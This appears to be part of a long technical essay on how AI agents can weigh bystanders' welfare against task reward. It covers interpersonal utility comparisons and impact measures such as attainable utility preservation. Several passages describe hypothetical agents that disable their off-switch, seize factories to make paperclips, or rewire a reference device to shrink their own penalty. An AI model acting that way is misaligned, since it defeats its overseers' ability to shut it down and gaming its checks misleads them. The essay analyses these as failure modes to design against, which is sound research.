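Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which would stand even if all three premises were true. A person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities partly reflect her attitude to risk, so they may not be proportional to her well-being. Suppose two people have well-being levels of 9 and 0 under plan X, and 4 and 4 under plan Y. Total well-being is higher under X, by 9 to 8. But if both people are cautious about gambles, and their utilities are the square roots of their well-being levels, those utilities are 3 and 0 under X and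 2 and 2 under Y, so Y has the higher total utility, by 4 to 3. Harsanyi's theorem is about sums of these utilities, not the total well-being that utilitarians wanted to maximize.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act like a utilitarian and disguise it with terminology. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" probably had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory. If there was no prior fact that the levels were 9, 0 and 4, Harsanyi was free to define the word precisely and prove something about it. This answer fits a caring agent well enough, since an agent that maximizes expected return already uses numbers as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory prescribes. It would not satisfy someone who believes, as Sen does, that introspection gives a measure of welfare independent of gambles.

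Greaves concedes another objection, which matters more for a caring weight. Suppose the overall ranking follows the gardener's utility plus twice the cyclist's. Doubling all the cyclist's utilities turns the weights into 1 and 1 without changing his preferences, so the 2 mixes an exchange rate with a moral weight, just as w does. Even if everyone's well-being had a common unit, the theorem would permit a ranking that counts one caste's well-being ten times as much as another's. Some later theorems add anonymity, the premise that swapping two people's utilities makes an outcome no better or worse overall. But swapping numbers between two scales is impartial only if the scales have the same unit.

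### Imagining being the other person

Harsanyi thought we can compare people's welfare by imagining ourselves in their place. To judge what a concert ticket would mean to a friend, he would imagine having the friend's tastes and upbringing as well as the ticket. He wrote this as one function V(A, R), where A is someone's situation and R lists the personal characteristics that explain her preferences, such as her genes, education and experience. Because R accounts for every difference between people, V is the same for everyone. Nobody knows V exactly, so people make mistakes, especially about those from very different backgrounds, but Harsanyi insisted that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He allowed that we may be unable to make some comparisons, for example when admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art claim to get great pleasure from it.

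However, V can be rescaled separately for each person, just like the utilities it replaces. If V(A, R) predicts everyone's choices, so does c(R) · V(A, R), where c(R) is any positive number that depends on the person. Setting c to 100 for people with the gardener's characteristics and to 1 for everyone else leaves the predicted choices unchanged but makes each of her gains a hundred times larger relative to other people's. Psychological laws that explain how people come to have their preferences don't determine c.

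The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a closely related objection in the journal *Mind* in 1995. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary of his article that a language model wrote and Hausman called accurate, adds that the observer's own preferences can't provide the comparison. An observer might prefer to be Jill rather than Ira because Jill is nobler, not because she is better off. If he prefers Jill's life because he thinks she is better off, he has already made the comparison that his preference was supposed to explain.

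### Rough comparisons

Sen proposed that people can often compare welfare roughly, even if nobody can name an exact exchange rate. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Anyone who answers no has ruled out some exchange rates without choosing one. Sen therefore suggested considering a range of rates and ranking one option above another only if it does better at every rate in the range.

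In Craft World, for example, a designer might give the second agent a moral weight of 0.5 and believe that k is between 0.1 and 1.5. The caring weight is then between 0.05 and 0.75, and returning the key is the best policy throughout that range. If k could be as high as 10, the caring weight could reach 5. The designer could still rule out leaving with the key, but could no longer tell whether returning it or letting the other agent go first was better. If k could be any positive number, any of the three policies could be best, and the designer could exclude only policies that are worse for both agents.

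This approach requires less precision, but the designer still has to justify the limits of the range. Robbins's visitor has an exchange rate of ten in mind, and choosing a range from one half to two assumes without argument that he is wrong. An agent also has to act when the ranking doesn't order its options, so the designer needs a further rule for those cases, such as asking a person.

### Underdetermined or indeterminate

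List distinguishes two claims that are often confused. Comparisons of welfare are *underdetermined* if the evidence fits several incompatible ones. They are also *indeterminate* if no fact makes one of these correct. The philosopher W. V. Quine made both claims about translation. If speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that no evidence about their behaviour could settle which. People still translate successfully because they follow conventions for choosing between such translations. List argues that comparisons of welfare could work the same way.

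To test the idea, he supposes that observers know everyone's choices between all gambles and have perfect records of facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity. Even if the gardener and the cyclist react identically, the records don't prove the natural inference that they feel equally strongly. A sceptic can multiply her utilities by 10, assume that each of her units produces a tenth of the measured reaction, and fit the records exactly as well. To rule out that hypothesis, the observers have to assume that utility produces reactions at the same rate in everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis made a similar assumption about machines when they gave every agent the same consistency of choice.

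Harsanyi defended the assumption as good scientific method. He argued that when two people react alike in every observable way, there is no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. This argument supports a default, but it is little help with people who react differently. A stoic and someone who cries easily might differ in how much they feel or only in how much they show. The same question arises in Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which builds on the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Using this increase as a common unit means assuming that it matters equally for everyone.

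List's other way to break the tie needs only people's choices between gambles and two reference situations, such as deprivation and plenty. If everyone agrees to treat the move from the first to the second as an equal gain for each person, that fixes the units of every person's scale. The choice of situations can change the decision. Suppose a robot must either cross the gardener's flowers, which takes 10 points from her, or block the cyclist's path, which takes 3 from him. If going from destitution to a comfortable life is worth 100 points on her scale and 20 on his, one of his points equals five of hers. His loss would amount to 15 of her points, so the robot crosses the flowers. If the upper situation is instead adequate food and housing, worth 30 points to her and 15 to him, one of his points equals only two of hers. The robot then blocks his path, because his loss amounts to only 6 of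 her points.

Some philosophers think List leaves too much to convention. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* argues that we can be sure there is a fact about whose preference is stronger even when we lack the evidence to tell whose is. *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good: Epistemic not Impossible* (2016) takes a similar position. If these papers are right, an exchange rate can be wrong even when it fits all the evidence, and an agent's designer has reason to keep considering several candidate rates.

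### Taking preference satisfaction literally

Hausman's 1995 article is about the theory that a person is well off to the extent that the world is as she prefers it to be, regardless of how she feels about it. If her preferences are only a ranking of possible worlds, then comparing her with the cyclist means asking who is higher up their own ranking. Counting the options above and below doesn't work, because the count depends on how finely one divides them, and there are infinitely many once gambles are included. The comparison is clear only at the ends of the rankings, where two people who have everything they want are equally well satisfied, as are two people who have nothing they want.

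Where von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have a top and a bottom, Hausman thinks that only one comparison is correct. He sets each person's worst conceivable outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Other writers had proposed this *zero-one rule* because it seemed fair to give everyone a scale of the same length. Hausman derives it from the theory itself. Anyone who claims that the gardener's worst outcome is worse than the cyclist's must have something in mind besides preference satisfaction, since neither of them would have any preferences satisfied at all. (Normalizing by the range of outcomes that are actually possible in a task is a different rule, because Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of.)

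Hausman then uses the rule to argue against the theory. Suppose the gardener's scale runs over 2,000 points and she loses 10 when someone tramples her flowers, which is 0.005 of the whole. After reading a novel, she can imagine a bliss 2,000 points better than anything she had thought of before. The same loss is now 0.0025 of her scale, so a robot that follows the rule gives her flowers half as much weight. Hausman concludes that welfare can't be preference satisfaction, because people need to compare welfare and the only comparison this theory allows is unacceptable. In a discussion below the summary, one reader objects that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

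In a 1996 reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub disputes Hausman's argument that the zero-one rule is the only option. She adds that if failing to give acceptable comparisons is enough to reject a theory of welfare, other plausible theories would have to be rejected too. Hausman's argument still raises a difficulty for a bystander value learned from choices. Such a value measures how far someone gets what she prefers, and designers who want it to stand for her welfare need further evidence about how much getting it matters to her.

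### What each considerate reward has to compare

How much an agent needs to compare people's welfare depends on its formula. We can sort the variants that Alamdari and colleagues propose using the distinction between comparing levels of welfare and comparing units of welfare, which Harsanyi credits to Sen. The last column of the table lists constants that can be added to bystanders' values without changing the way the agent chooses to finish its task.

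| Bystander term | What needs a common measure | Harmless constants |
|---|---|---|
| weighted sum or average of values | units | a different one for each person |
| sum that counts only losses from the starting state | units | a different one for each person |
| value of the worst-off bystander, equal coefficients | units and levels | the same one for everyone |
| value of the worst-off bystander, unequal coefficients | units, levels and the zero | none |

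The worst-off rule needs common levels, but the second row doesn't, because it compares each person only with her own starting point. Suppose crossing the flowers leaves the gardener at −10 and the cyclist at −5, while going around leaves them at 0 and −8. The lowest value is −10 if the robot crosses and −8 if it goes around, so it goes around. Adding 5 to both of the gardener's values changes none of her preferences, but the lowest value is now −5 if the robot crosses and still −8 if it goes around, so it crosses. A sum would favour going around by 7 points in both cases.

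Here, if we can compare two people's levels of welfare, we can also compare the sizes of their gains and losses. If the gardener is exactly as well off with trampled flowers as the cyclist is after a fall, and as well off with intact flowers as he is when riding, then her loss is the same size as his. As Harsanyi points out, we can then use each person's own scale to compare all their other gains and losses.

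Unequal coefficients create a further problem, because the rule multiplies each person's value by a coefficient before the lowest is selected. With coefficients of 1 for the gardener and 2 for the cyclist, the lowest weighted values in the original example are −10 for crossing and −16 for going around, so the robot crosses. If everyone's values were 20 points higher before weighting, the lowest would be 10 and 20, and the robot would go around. A larger coefficient makes a person look worse off when her value is negative and better off when it is positive. Without a meaningful zero, a designer can't tell whether raising someone's coefficient gives that person more protection or less.

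Comparison is necessary even with a single bystander if the agent is unsure what she wants. If she is a gardener, one hypothesis might be that she loves her roses and another that she loves her lawn, each with its own value function. Averaging the two functions requires a common unit, and planning for the worse of the two requires common levels as well. Her choices can show which hypothesis is more likely, but not how to scale one value function relative to the other.

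### The utility monster

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick took the worry about scales to an extreme by imagining a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from whatever others give up than they lose. Anyone who wants to maximize total utility would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell discusses the monster and the broader problem of comparing preferences, which a machine faces when it acts for many people.

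List applies the idea of a utility monster to ordinary people, as the rival hypothesis that one of two people who behave identically is a thousand times more sensitive than the other. According to Hausman, someone who has only a ranking of outcomes can't claim to be a monster, because a ranking doesn't show how large any gain is. His zero-one rule also excludes monsters, because it makes everyone's scale the same length, but for the same reason it excludes every real difference in overall sensitivity.

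A weighted sum has no such protection. A change of unit can give another party the same effect on the agent as a utility monster, as happened in Craft World once the second agent's rewards were 100 times larger. The task reward can be inflated too. If a delivery is worth a million points, the robot will cross any number of flower beds to make it. The gardener might really be more sensitive than other people, but the million points are only a number that a designer chose.

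### From task reward to someone's welfare

Task reward is nobody's welfare. It stands for a job, and a job matters because someone wants it done. Comparing it with the gardener's welfare therefore takes two steps. The designer first has to find out what a point of task reward is worth to the person the agent serves, and then how that person's welfare compares with the gardener's. If a task point is worth *a* points of welfare to the customer who ordered the parcel, and one point of the gardener's welfare is as large as *b* points of the customer's, the exchange rate is

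k = b / a

Suppose the customer loses 0.2 points of welfare for each step of delay, and one of the gardener's points equals half of one of the customer's. Then k is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Going around the flower bed takes 4 extra steps, so the customer would lose 0.8 points. If the robot crossed the flowers, the gardener would lose the equivalent of 5 of the customer's points. With a moral weight of 1, the caring weight is 2.5, far above the 0.4 at which the robot starts to go around. It would cross the flowers only if the gardener's moral weight were below 0.16.

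The value of *a* involves only one person, so the objections to comparing people don't apply to it. The customer can say which delays she would accept in exchange for other things she cares about, and her choices between gambles can put the delays and those other things on one scale. Estimating *a* can still fail for other reasons. If she is about to leave for the airport, thirty steps of delay may make no difference to her and the thirty-first may make the delivery worthless. No single *a* describes that, so the designer would have to change the task reward itself. Points added only to guide the agent during training are worth nothing to her. If the agent serves a company, the points may not correspond to any one person's welfare, and the designer has to decide which customers, employees and owners to count before estimating *a*.

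The dispute between Robbins, Harsanyi and their successors is entirely about *b*. A designer who agrees with Robbins will regard *b* as a moral choice, but can still measure *a* and tell the customer what that choice means for her. At a caring weight of 2.5, the robot will delay the customer's parcel by up to two and a half steps, or half a point of her welfare, to spare the gardener a loss of one point.

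## Dividing harm by the impact of a reference action

A designer can also choose a unit without asking anyone about their welfare. She picks a small, familiar action, called a *reference action*, estimates how much it changes the world, and expresses every other change as a multiple of that amount. If ringing a doorbell counts as 1, crossing a flower bed might count as 40. The idea comes from research on *impact measures*, which penalize an agent for changing the world more than its job requires. The main proposals date from 2015 to 2020 and deal with bystanders only indirectly. But an impact penalty needs a unit for the same reason a bystander's loss does, because both enter the agent's objective as a number times a coefficient.

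### A penalty with a free coefficient

A very powerful AI with the goal of filtering spam might shut down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to make such simple goals safe by giving the AI the utility

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the goal, R measures the AI's impact, and μ is a scaling factor. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. This fixes the zero of the penalty but not its unit.

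They also put an upper limit on u, and recommend that the AI be able to get close to it easily. Suppose instead that u counts paperclips without limit and μ is a million. Taking over the world's factories might have an R of a million, making the penalty a trillion, but the takeover still improves the AI's score if it yields more than a trillion paperclips. Raising μ only raises the number of paperclips required. If u stays between 0 and 1, however, the AI never accepts a penalty above 1, because it would score better by having no impact. Its impact is therefore at most 1/μ.

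That limit is in units of R, which depend on how the designer defines impact. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's definitions, the designer lists millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so R can't exceed 1, and with μ below 1 even the largest possible impact would not outweigh completing the goal. Another definition compares the expected values of many utility functions with and without the AI, and takes the largest difference. If someone multiplied one of those functions by 1,000, that function would probably produce the largest difference, and the AI would have to leave whatever the function measures almost unchanged.

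### One paperclip as the unit

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Most of the goals in the range serve only to detect changes, and the agent doesn't pursue them.

The first version of AUP, from 2018, contains a detailed attempt to construct a unit. Each goal is a utility function with scores from 0 to 1, and its score is 0 if the agent has been shut down. For each goal, the agent estimates the best score it could still expect after taking some action and after the *no-op*, which is doing nothing. The action's penalty is a weighted sum of the absolute differences between these two estimates across all goals. The weights add to at most 1, so the penalty is between 0 and 1.

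For the unit, the designer builds a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. The agent doesn't have to send the signal. At every step it estimates the penalty that sending it would have, and this number is the *impact unit*. The designer then chooses a budget of N units, and the agent maximizes

u − (sum of the penalties of its actions) / (N × impact unit)

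Since u is at most 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the agent never chooses a plan with an expected total impact above N units. Suppose the impact unit is one paperclip's worth of impact, which has a penalty of 0.0001, and N is 50. An action with a penalty of 0.001 then has an impact of 10 paperclips and lowers the agent's score by 0.2. The caring weight on each paperclip's worth of impact is 1/N, or 0.02, so a designer who chooses N = 50 treats one paperclip's impact as a fiftieth of the value of the whole task. A designer can judge that comparison more easily than a bare coefficient because both sides of it are concrete.

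The choice of impact unit can determine whether the agent acts. In one example, the agent's task is to get a square painted, which it can do by knocking over a bucket. There are four equally weighted goals: the square painted, the square unpainted, the agent inside a closet, and the agent outside it. Knocking over the bucket makes one of these goals unattainable, so the penalty is 0.25. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, knocking over the bucket scores 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the agent does it. If the impact unit were 0.2, the same action would score −0.25, and the agent would leave the bucket alone.

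Harm is divided by the impact unit, so an agent could lower its own penalty by making the reference action more harmful. For example, it might rewire the device so that each paperclip uses up a warehouse of steel. The 2018 version therefore applies a penalty of 1.01, slightly more than the task can ever be worth, to any action that the agent expects to raise the impact unit.

The reference action might also have an unusually large impact by accident. To keep the unit no larger than the impact of one paperclip, the designer can choose 50 similar actions, take the smallest impact that isn't zero, and keep the smallest value the agent has ever calculated. But estimates contain errors, and taking the minimum favors estimates that are too low. If the true impact is 0.0001 and a single estimate comes out at 0.00001, the agent's budget permanently shrinks to a tenth.

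If the impact unit is zero, the penalty can't be divided by it. The long-term penalty's unit would be zero if the agent were certain that it would be shut down whatever it did, since its actions then couldn't change what it could achieve later. In such cases the rule gives every action except the no-op a penalty of 1.01, so the agent stops and its operators can take it offline. An all-powerful agent would stop too, because it could undo any change, so making a paperclip would have no impact.

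### Objections to the impact unit

One critic asked how the agent would recognize actions that raise the impact unit. The proposal's author replied that any increase in the unit's expected value would count. The critic expected this to rule out about half of all actions, presumably because small side effects raise the unit about as often as they lower it. That would be a serious problem for an agent that works in many small steps, and the author conceded the point.

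Another objection concerns people's reactions. Suppose everyone is used to the paperclip device, but anything else the agent does makes people slightly more likely to shut the agent down. Shutdown reduces every attainable score to 0. If the average score was 0.5, an action that raises the probability of shutdown by 0.1 percentage points has an impact of 0.0005. With an impact unit of 0.0001, this counts as 5 paperclips even if the action changes nothing else. The author accepted that this might restrict the agent too much, but hoped it would also steer it towards actions that people approve of.

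The same critic pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet almost all of the author's requirements for an impact measure but stop the agent from doing anything. The author answered that a good measure also has to capture a natural concept. The critic thought people could disagree about what is natural, but not about whether an agent that never acts is useless. The critic also doubted that any measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. The author thought it was too early to conclude this, because similar pessimism about impact measures had already turned out to be wrong.

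The number of paperclips also depends on how finely the designer divides a plan into actions. Suppose the agent's plan raises the attainable score for a single goal from 0.50 to 0.53, then lowers it to 0.51. If the plan counts as one action, its impact is 0.01. If it counts as two, its impact is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The reference action is a single action either way, so splitting the plan makes it look five times as harmful.

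AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This discourages the agent from collecting resources or avoiding shutdown, but it may also make the agent settle for a worse solution than it needs to for safety. A similar penalty on changes in people's abilities would stop the agent from helping anyone.

### The total attainable value as the divisor

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave AUP a simpler formula and tested it. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

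R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

where R is the task reward and λ is the coefficient. The designer supplies several *auxiliary rewards*, which play the part of the goals in the 2018 version. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return on auxiliary reward i that the agent can still get after taking action a. The formula divides by Scale because the sizes of these values are arbitrary.

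Turner and colleagues offer two choices for Scale. One is the penalty of some mild action, which corresponds to the impact unit. The other is the total value that the agent could still attain after doing nothing, Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op). This second choice requires auxiliary rewards that are never negative. If the total is 200 and an action's changes to the individual values add up to 30, the ratio is 0.15.

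Turner and colleagues tested the second choice in five small grid worlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards and a coefficient of 0.67. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead got the best possible outcome in all five worlds. They found that as few as five auxiliary rewards were enough, even though none contained information about crates or people. They take this as evidence that actions that damage the agent's ability to achieve one goal tend to damage its ability to achieve many others.

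The experiments also show the benefit of dividing. Although the auxiliary rewards were random and the worlds differed, the agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no auxiliary reward. The penalty is therefore the entire attainable value, which is also the divisor, so the ratio is 1. A goal worth 1 then gives the agent 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent does better by staying away.

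If the goal were worth 10, the agent would receive 10 − λ for reaching it, and the threshold would be 10. The formula normalizes the penalty but not the task reward. At the default coefficient of 0.67, a side effect with a ratio of 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.335, which is about a third of a goal worth 1 but only about 3% of a goal worth 10. The best policy stays the same if the designer multiplies λ and the task reward by the same constant, as in any weighted sum, and Turner and colleagues prove this for AUP.

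The threshold also shows a weakness in what AUP measures. AUP treats finishing the job as a loss of all the agent's abilities, because nothing the agent could do afterwards earns any reward. But if the job is delivering a parcel, a gardener next door wouldn't consider its completion a catastrophe. The 2018 version explicitly uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, and the two have little to do with each other at the end of an episode.

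The penalty also depends on how far ahead the agent compares outcomes. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent remains switched on, and the agent will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the penalty is only 1, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. If it compares disabling the switch with being off, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments. The version of AUP that looked one step ahead left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and with λ that high it could no longer reach goals in the other worlds.

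### Constants and pooled people

If the penalty is divided by the total attainable value, adding a positive constant to an auxiliary reward shrinks the result. Suppose an auxiliary value is 10 if the agent does nothing and 5 if it breaks a vase, so the scaled penalty is 5/10, or 0.5. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the designer adds 9 points to the auxiliary reward at every step, the values rise by 90 to 100 and 95, and the scaled penalty falls to 5/100, or 0.05. Dividing by the penalty of a reference action avoids this, because both penalties are differences between values and the constant cancels in each. Turner and colleagues prove that, with this divisor, applying the same positive affine transformation to all the auxiliary rewards leaves the scaled penalty unchanged.

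But the proof assumes that the auxiliary rewards never stop. If finishing the task ends the episode, the value after finishing is 0, and adding a constant to the rewards doesn't raise it. The penalty for finishing then rises from 10 to 100, while the penalty for breaking the vase stays at 5. Breaking the vase goes from half as bad as finishing to a twentieth as bad. Changing the divisor can't correct this, because both penalties are divided by the same number.

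This can leave the designer without any workable coefficient. Suppose the task is worth 1 if the agent takes a shortcut that breaks the vase and 0.9 if it takes a careful route. With no discounting, and with the penalty divided by the total attainable value, the agent spares the vase when 0.5λ is more than 0.1, or λ is above 0.2. It finishes by the careful route if λ is below 0.9, so any coefficient between 0.2 and 0.9 works. After the designer adds the constant, sparing the vase requires λ to be above 2, and at that level the agent never finishes the task.

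Adding different people's values before dividing creates another problem. Suppose an action takes 5 points from a gardener who could otherwise attain 10, and 10 points from a cyclist who could otherwise attain 1,000. The second row of the table shows the same situation with the gardener's numbers multiplied by 100.

| Gardener's loss | Cyclist's loss | Total loss / total value | Average of separate ratios |
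|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 10 | 10 out of 1,000 | 15/1,010 ≈ 0.015 | 0.255 |
| 500 out of 1,000 | 10 out of 1,000 | 510/2,000 = 0.255 | 0.255 |

In the first row, the gardener loses half of what she could have had, but the pooled ratio is tiny because the cyclist's numbers are much larger. Changing the unit for her numbers makes the pooled ratio 17 times as large. Dividing each person's loss by that person's own total avoids this, since any factor applied to her numbers cancels.

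Dividing by the impact of a reference action solves the problem only if each person's loss is divided separately. Say that ringing a bell takes 0.1 points from the gardener and 2 from the cyclist. The pooled loss is 15/2.1, or about 7 bells, before her numbers change and 510/12, or about 43 bells, afterwards. Measured separately, her loss is 50 bells and his is 5, whatever units they use. Pooling did less damage in the grid worlds because all the auxiliary rewards came from the same range, between 0 and 1, but people's rewards don't share a range.

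### A larger test without a divisor

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living and dead cells grow and change by themselves. The agent earns task reward for actions such as building grey cells in marked areas. Its side-effect score measures how much the green cells differ from how they would have developed without it. A perfect score is 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

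The formula in this study has no divisor. The penalty is λ times the average change in the auxiliary values, and the standard set-up has only one auxiliary reward. It comes from a neural network that learns to compress what the agent sees into a single number. The agent first explores at random to train this network, then learns the corresponding values, and only then trains on the task with the penalty included. During this last stage the coefficient rises gradually to a final value. These are the results for different final values on one of the simpler tasks, together with those of an ordinary agent that had no penalty:

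| Final λ | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the ordinary agent's reward with about half the side effects. The side-effect score per point of reward fell from 0.14 without a penalty to 0.07 at 0.1, then rose to 0.08 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 1. Beyond 0.1, the agent caused less damage mainly because it did less, and at the highest setting it stopped moving.

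Because the penalty isn't normalized, these coefficients have no meaning outside this experiment. If the network's output were ten times as large and training were otherwise unchanged, a coefficient of 0.1 would have the effect that 1 has in the table, and the reward would fall from 30.9 to 3.2. The 0.1 here also can't be compared with the 0.67 from the grid worlds.

Turner and colleagues chose their settings on this task and then used them on three others. Compared with an ordinary agent, AUP reduced side effects by about a quarter on one task, 37% on another and 61% on the third. With four auxiliary rewards instead of one, the task reward fell to 9.6 and the side-effect score rose to 3.77, and with eight the task reward was only 0.2. The formula averages over the auxiliary rewards, so adding more doesn't by itself make the penalty larger. The result surprised the researchers, who had seen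 fewer side effects with more auxiliary rewards in the grid worlds.

### Relaxing the penalty until the agent acts

A designer who doesn't know the right coefficient can start with a very strict one and relax it until the agent does something useful. In the 2018 version, this means starting with a small budget N and raising it slowly. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ in the same way, to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

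This procedure doesn't require an exchange rate. If every impact number were 100 times as large, she would stop at a budget 100 times as large, and the agent would follow the same plan. However, the first plan the agent adopts as the budget rises isn't always the least harmful one. A plan with task utility u and an impact of h units is better than doing nothing when the budget N is greater than h/u. Suppose one plan achieves 0.05 of the task with an impact of 1 unit, and another achieves all of it with an impact of 10. The first needs a budget above 20, but the second only needs one above 10. At a budget of 11, the agent therefore goes straight from doing nothing to the plan with ten times the impact. This is less of a problem if near-perfect performance is easy to reach, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommend. The agent would adopt a plan that achieved 0.95 of the task with an impact of 1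 unit at a budget of 2.

The caring weight at which the designer stops also depends on how valuable the task is. Suppose the delivery robot can reach the customer only by its 6-step route across the gardener's flowers, which takes 10 points from the gardener. If the delivery is worth 20 points, the robot sets off once the caring weight is below 1.4, and if it is worth 200 points, the robot sets off below 19.4. In both cases the designer lowered the weight until the robot trampled the flowers, so the second number doesn't show greater concern for the gardener, though the designer might read it as much greater concern.

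Raising the budget can also remove other protections. In one example from 2018, an agent is 95% sure that a human will shut it down, and disabling the off-switch would let it reach its goal. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95. With an impact unit of 0.5 and a budget of 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone. With a budget of 3, the scaled penalty is 0.63 and the agent disables it. Nobody knows in advance which plans the next increase will allow, and a critic warned that people would be tempted to keep raising the budget. The author agreed that this was a danger, but saw no reliable way to calculate a safe and useful budget without using human values.

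### The agent's own reward as the yardstick

A later variant uses the agent's task reward as the only auxiliary reward. The agent pursues its task but receives a penalty for becoming better able to pursue it. The penalty is meant to discourage the agent from acquiring power, without requiring designers to specify anything about human values.

Without a divisor, this solves the problem of units, because rescaling the task reward rescales the penalty by the same factor and λ keeps its effect. Dividing the penalty by the total attainable value would bring the problem back, because the penalty would lose its unit while the task reward kept its own.

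Critics questioned whether the idea is clear enough to implement. They asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure cancer, and whether a factory agent that upgrades its machines is doing its job or gaining power. The author called these good questions and put off answering them. A more basic drawback for the gardener is that the variant doesn't penalize the robot for trampling her flowers, because trampling them doesn't affect its ability to deliver parcels. The two terms share a unit because both measure the agent's own reward.

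### A reference harm to a bystander

A unit for bystanders would need a reference harm that happens to a person. It could be a ten-second wait while the robot passes. Let dᵢ be the number of points that bystander i loses by waiting, and let Vᵢ be that person's value after an action. The agent could then maximize its task reward minus

w · Σ max(0, Vᵢ(no-op) − Vᵢ(a)) / dᵢ

This formula divides the harm to each person by the reference action's impact on that same person. It counts only losses, so the robot isn't penalized for helping. If the gardener loses 0.2 points by waiting, and her flowers are worth 10 points to her, then the flowers are worth 50 waits. The robot then takes the 4-step detour if w is above 0.08. Changing the unit or zero point of her scale doesn't affect the 50 or the 0.08.

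The task side also needs a reference unit, such as one step of delay. The designer can then state the weight as the number of steps the robot should add to a delivery to spare someone a ten-second wait. Customers and gardeners can debate that number without understanding rewards. The number also stays the same when someone rescales the task reward, as long as the program recalculates how many points a step is worth.

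The formula treats a ten-second wait as equally bad for everyone. List described the same kind of convention, but with the move from deprivation to plenty in place of a small annoyance. Suppose another gardener has bad knees and loses 2 points by standing still for ten seconds. If she cares as much about her flowers as the first gardener does, they are worth only 5 waits. At a weight of 0.1, the robot goes around the first gardener's flowers but tramples hers. The formula therefore gives people who suffer more from waiting less protection from other harms.

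Using several reference harms and taking the median for each person would reduce this problem. Taking the smallest, as the 2018 version does, would not work well here. A unit that is too small makes harms look larger, which is cautious as long as the robot has the option of doing nothing. But suppose it must either cross the first gardener's flowers, a loss of 50 waits, or block a cyclist's path, a loss of 60. If one low estimate halves the gardener's unit, her loss appears to be 100 waits, and the robot blocks the cyclist.

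Small harms are also difficult to measure. If the gardener's loss from waiting could be from 0.1 to 0.3 points, her flowers could be worth anywhere from 33 to 100 waits. A larger reference harm, such as missing a train, would be easier to detect, but how bad it is depends more on what each person had planned.

The robot could also change the unit. If it gets in the gardener's way every morning, she may start to find waiting twice as irritating. Her unit would then rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the harm of trampling her flowers would fall from 50 waits to 25. Annoying her would therefore make trampling her flowers easier to justify. The designer can prevent this by measuring each person's unit before the robot starts work and keeping it fixed afterwards.

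## Rescaling by the spread of possible outcomes

Using a reference action as the unit requires someone to choose the action. A designer can avoid that choice by listing everything the agent could do and measuring the gap between the best and worst outcomes, both for the agent's task and for the other people. If the gardener's best outcome is 10 points better than her worst, and the robot's slowest route takes 4 more steps than its fastest, then 10 points for the gardener and 4 steps for the robot each count as 1 on the common scale.

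### Three measures of spread

Call the task and each bystander a *party*, and let u(x) be the value of policy x to one party. Three rules for rescaling u are

range: (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

mean to maximum: (u(x) − mean u) / (max u − mean u)

variance: (u(x) − mean u) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. (Variance is σ², so the last rule gives every party a variance of 1.) The subtraction makes no difference to a sum, so only the divisor matters. If the divisor is S₁ for the task and S₂ for a bystander, an agent that adds the rescaled values with a weight of v behaves like one with a caring weight of

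w = v · S₁/S₂

Each rule therefore sets the exchange rate k to S₁/S₂ and leaves v as the moral weight. Multiplying the bystander's rewards by 100 also multiplies S₂ by 100, so behaviour stays the same. A party that values every policy equally has a spread of zero, which can't be a divisor, but that party can't affect the choice anyway.

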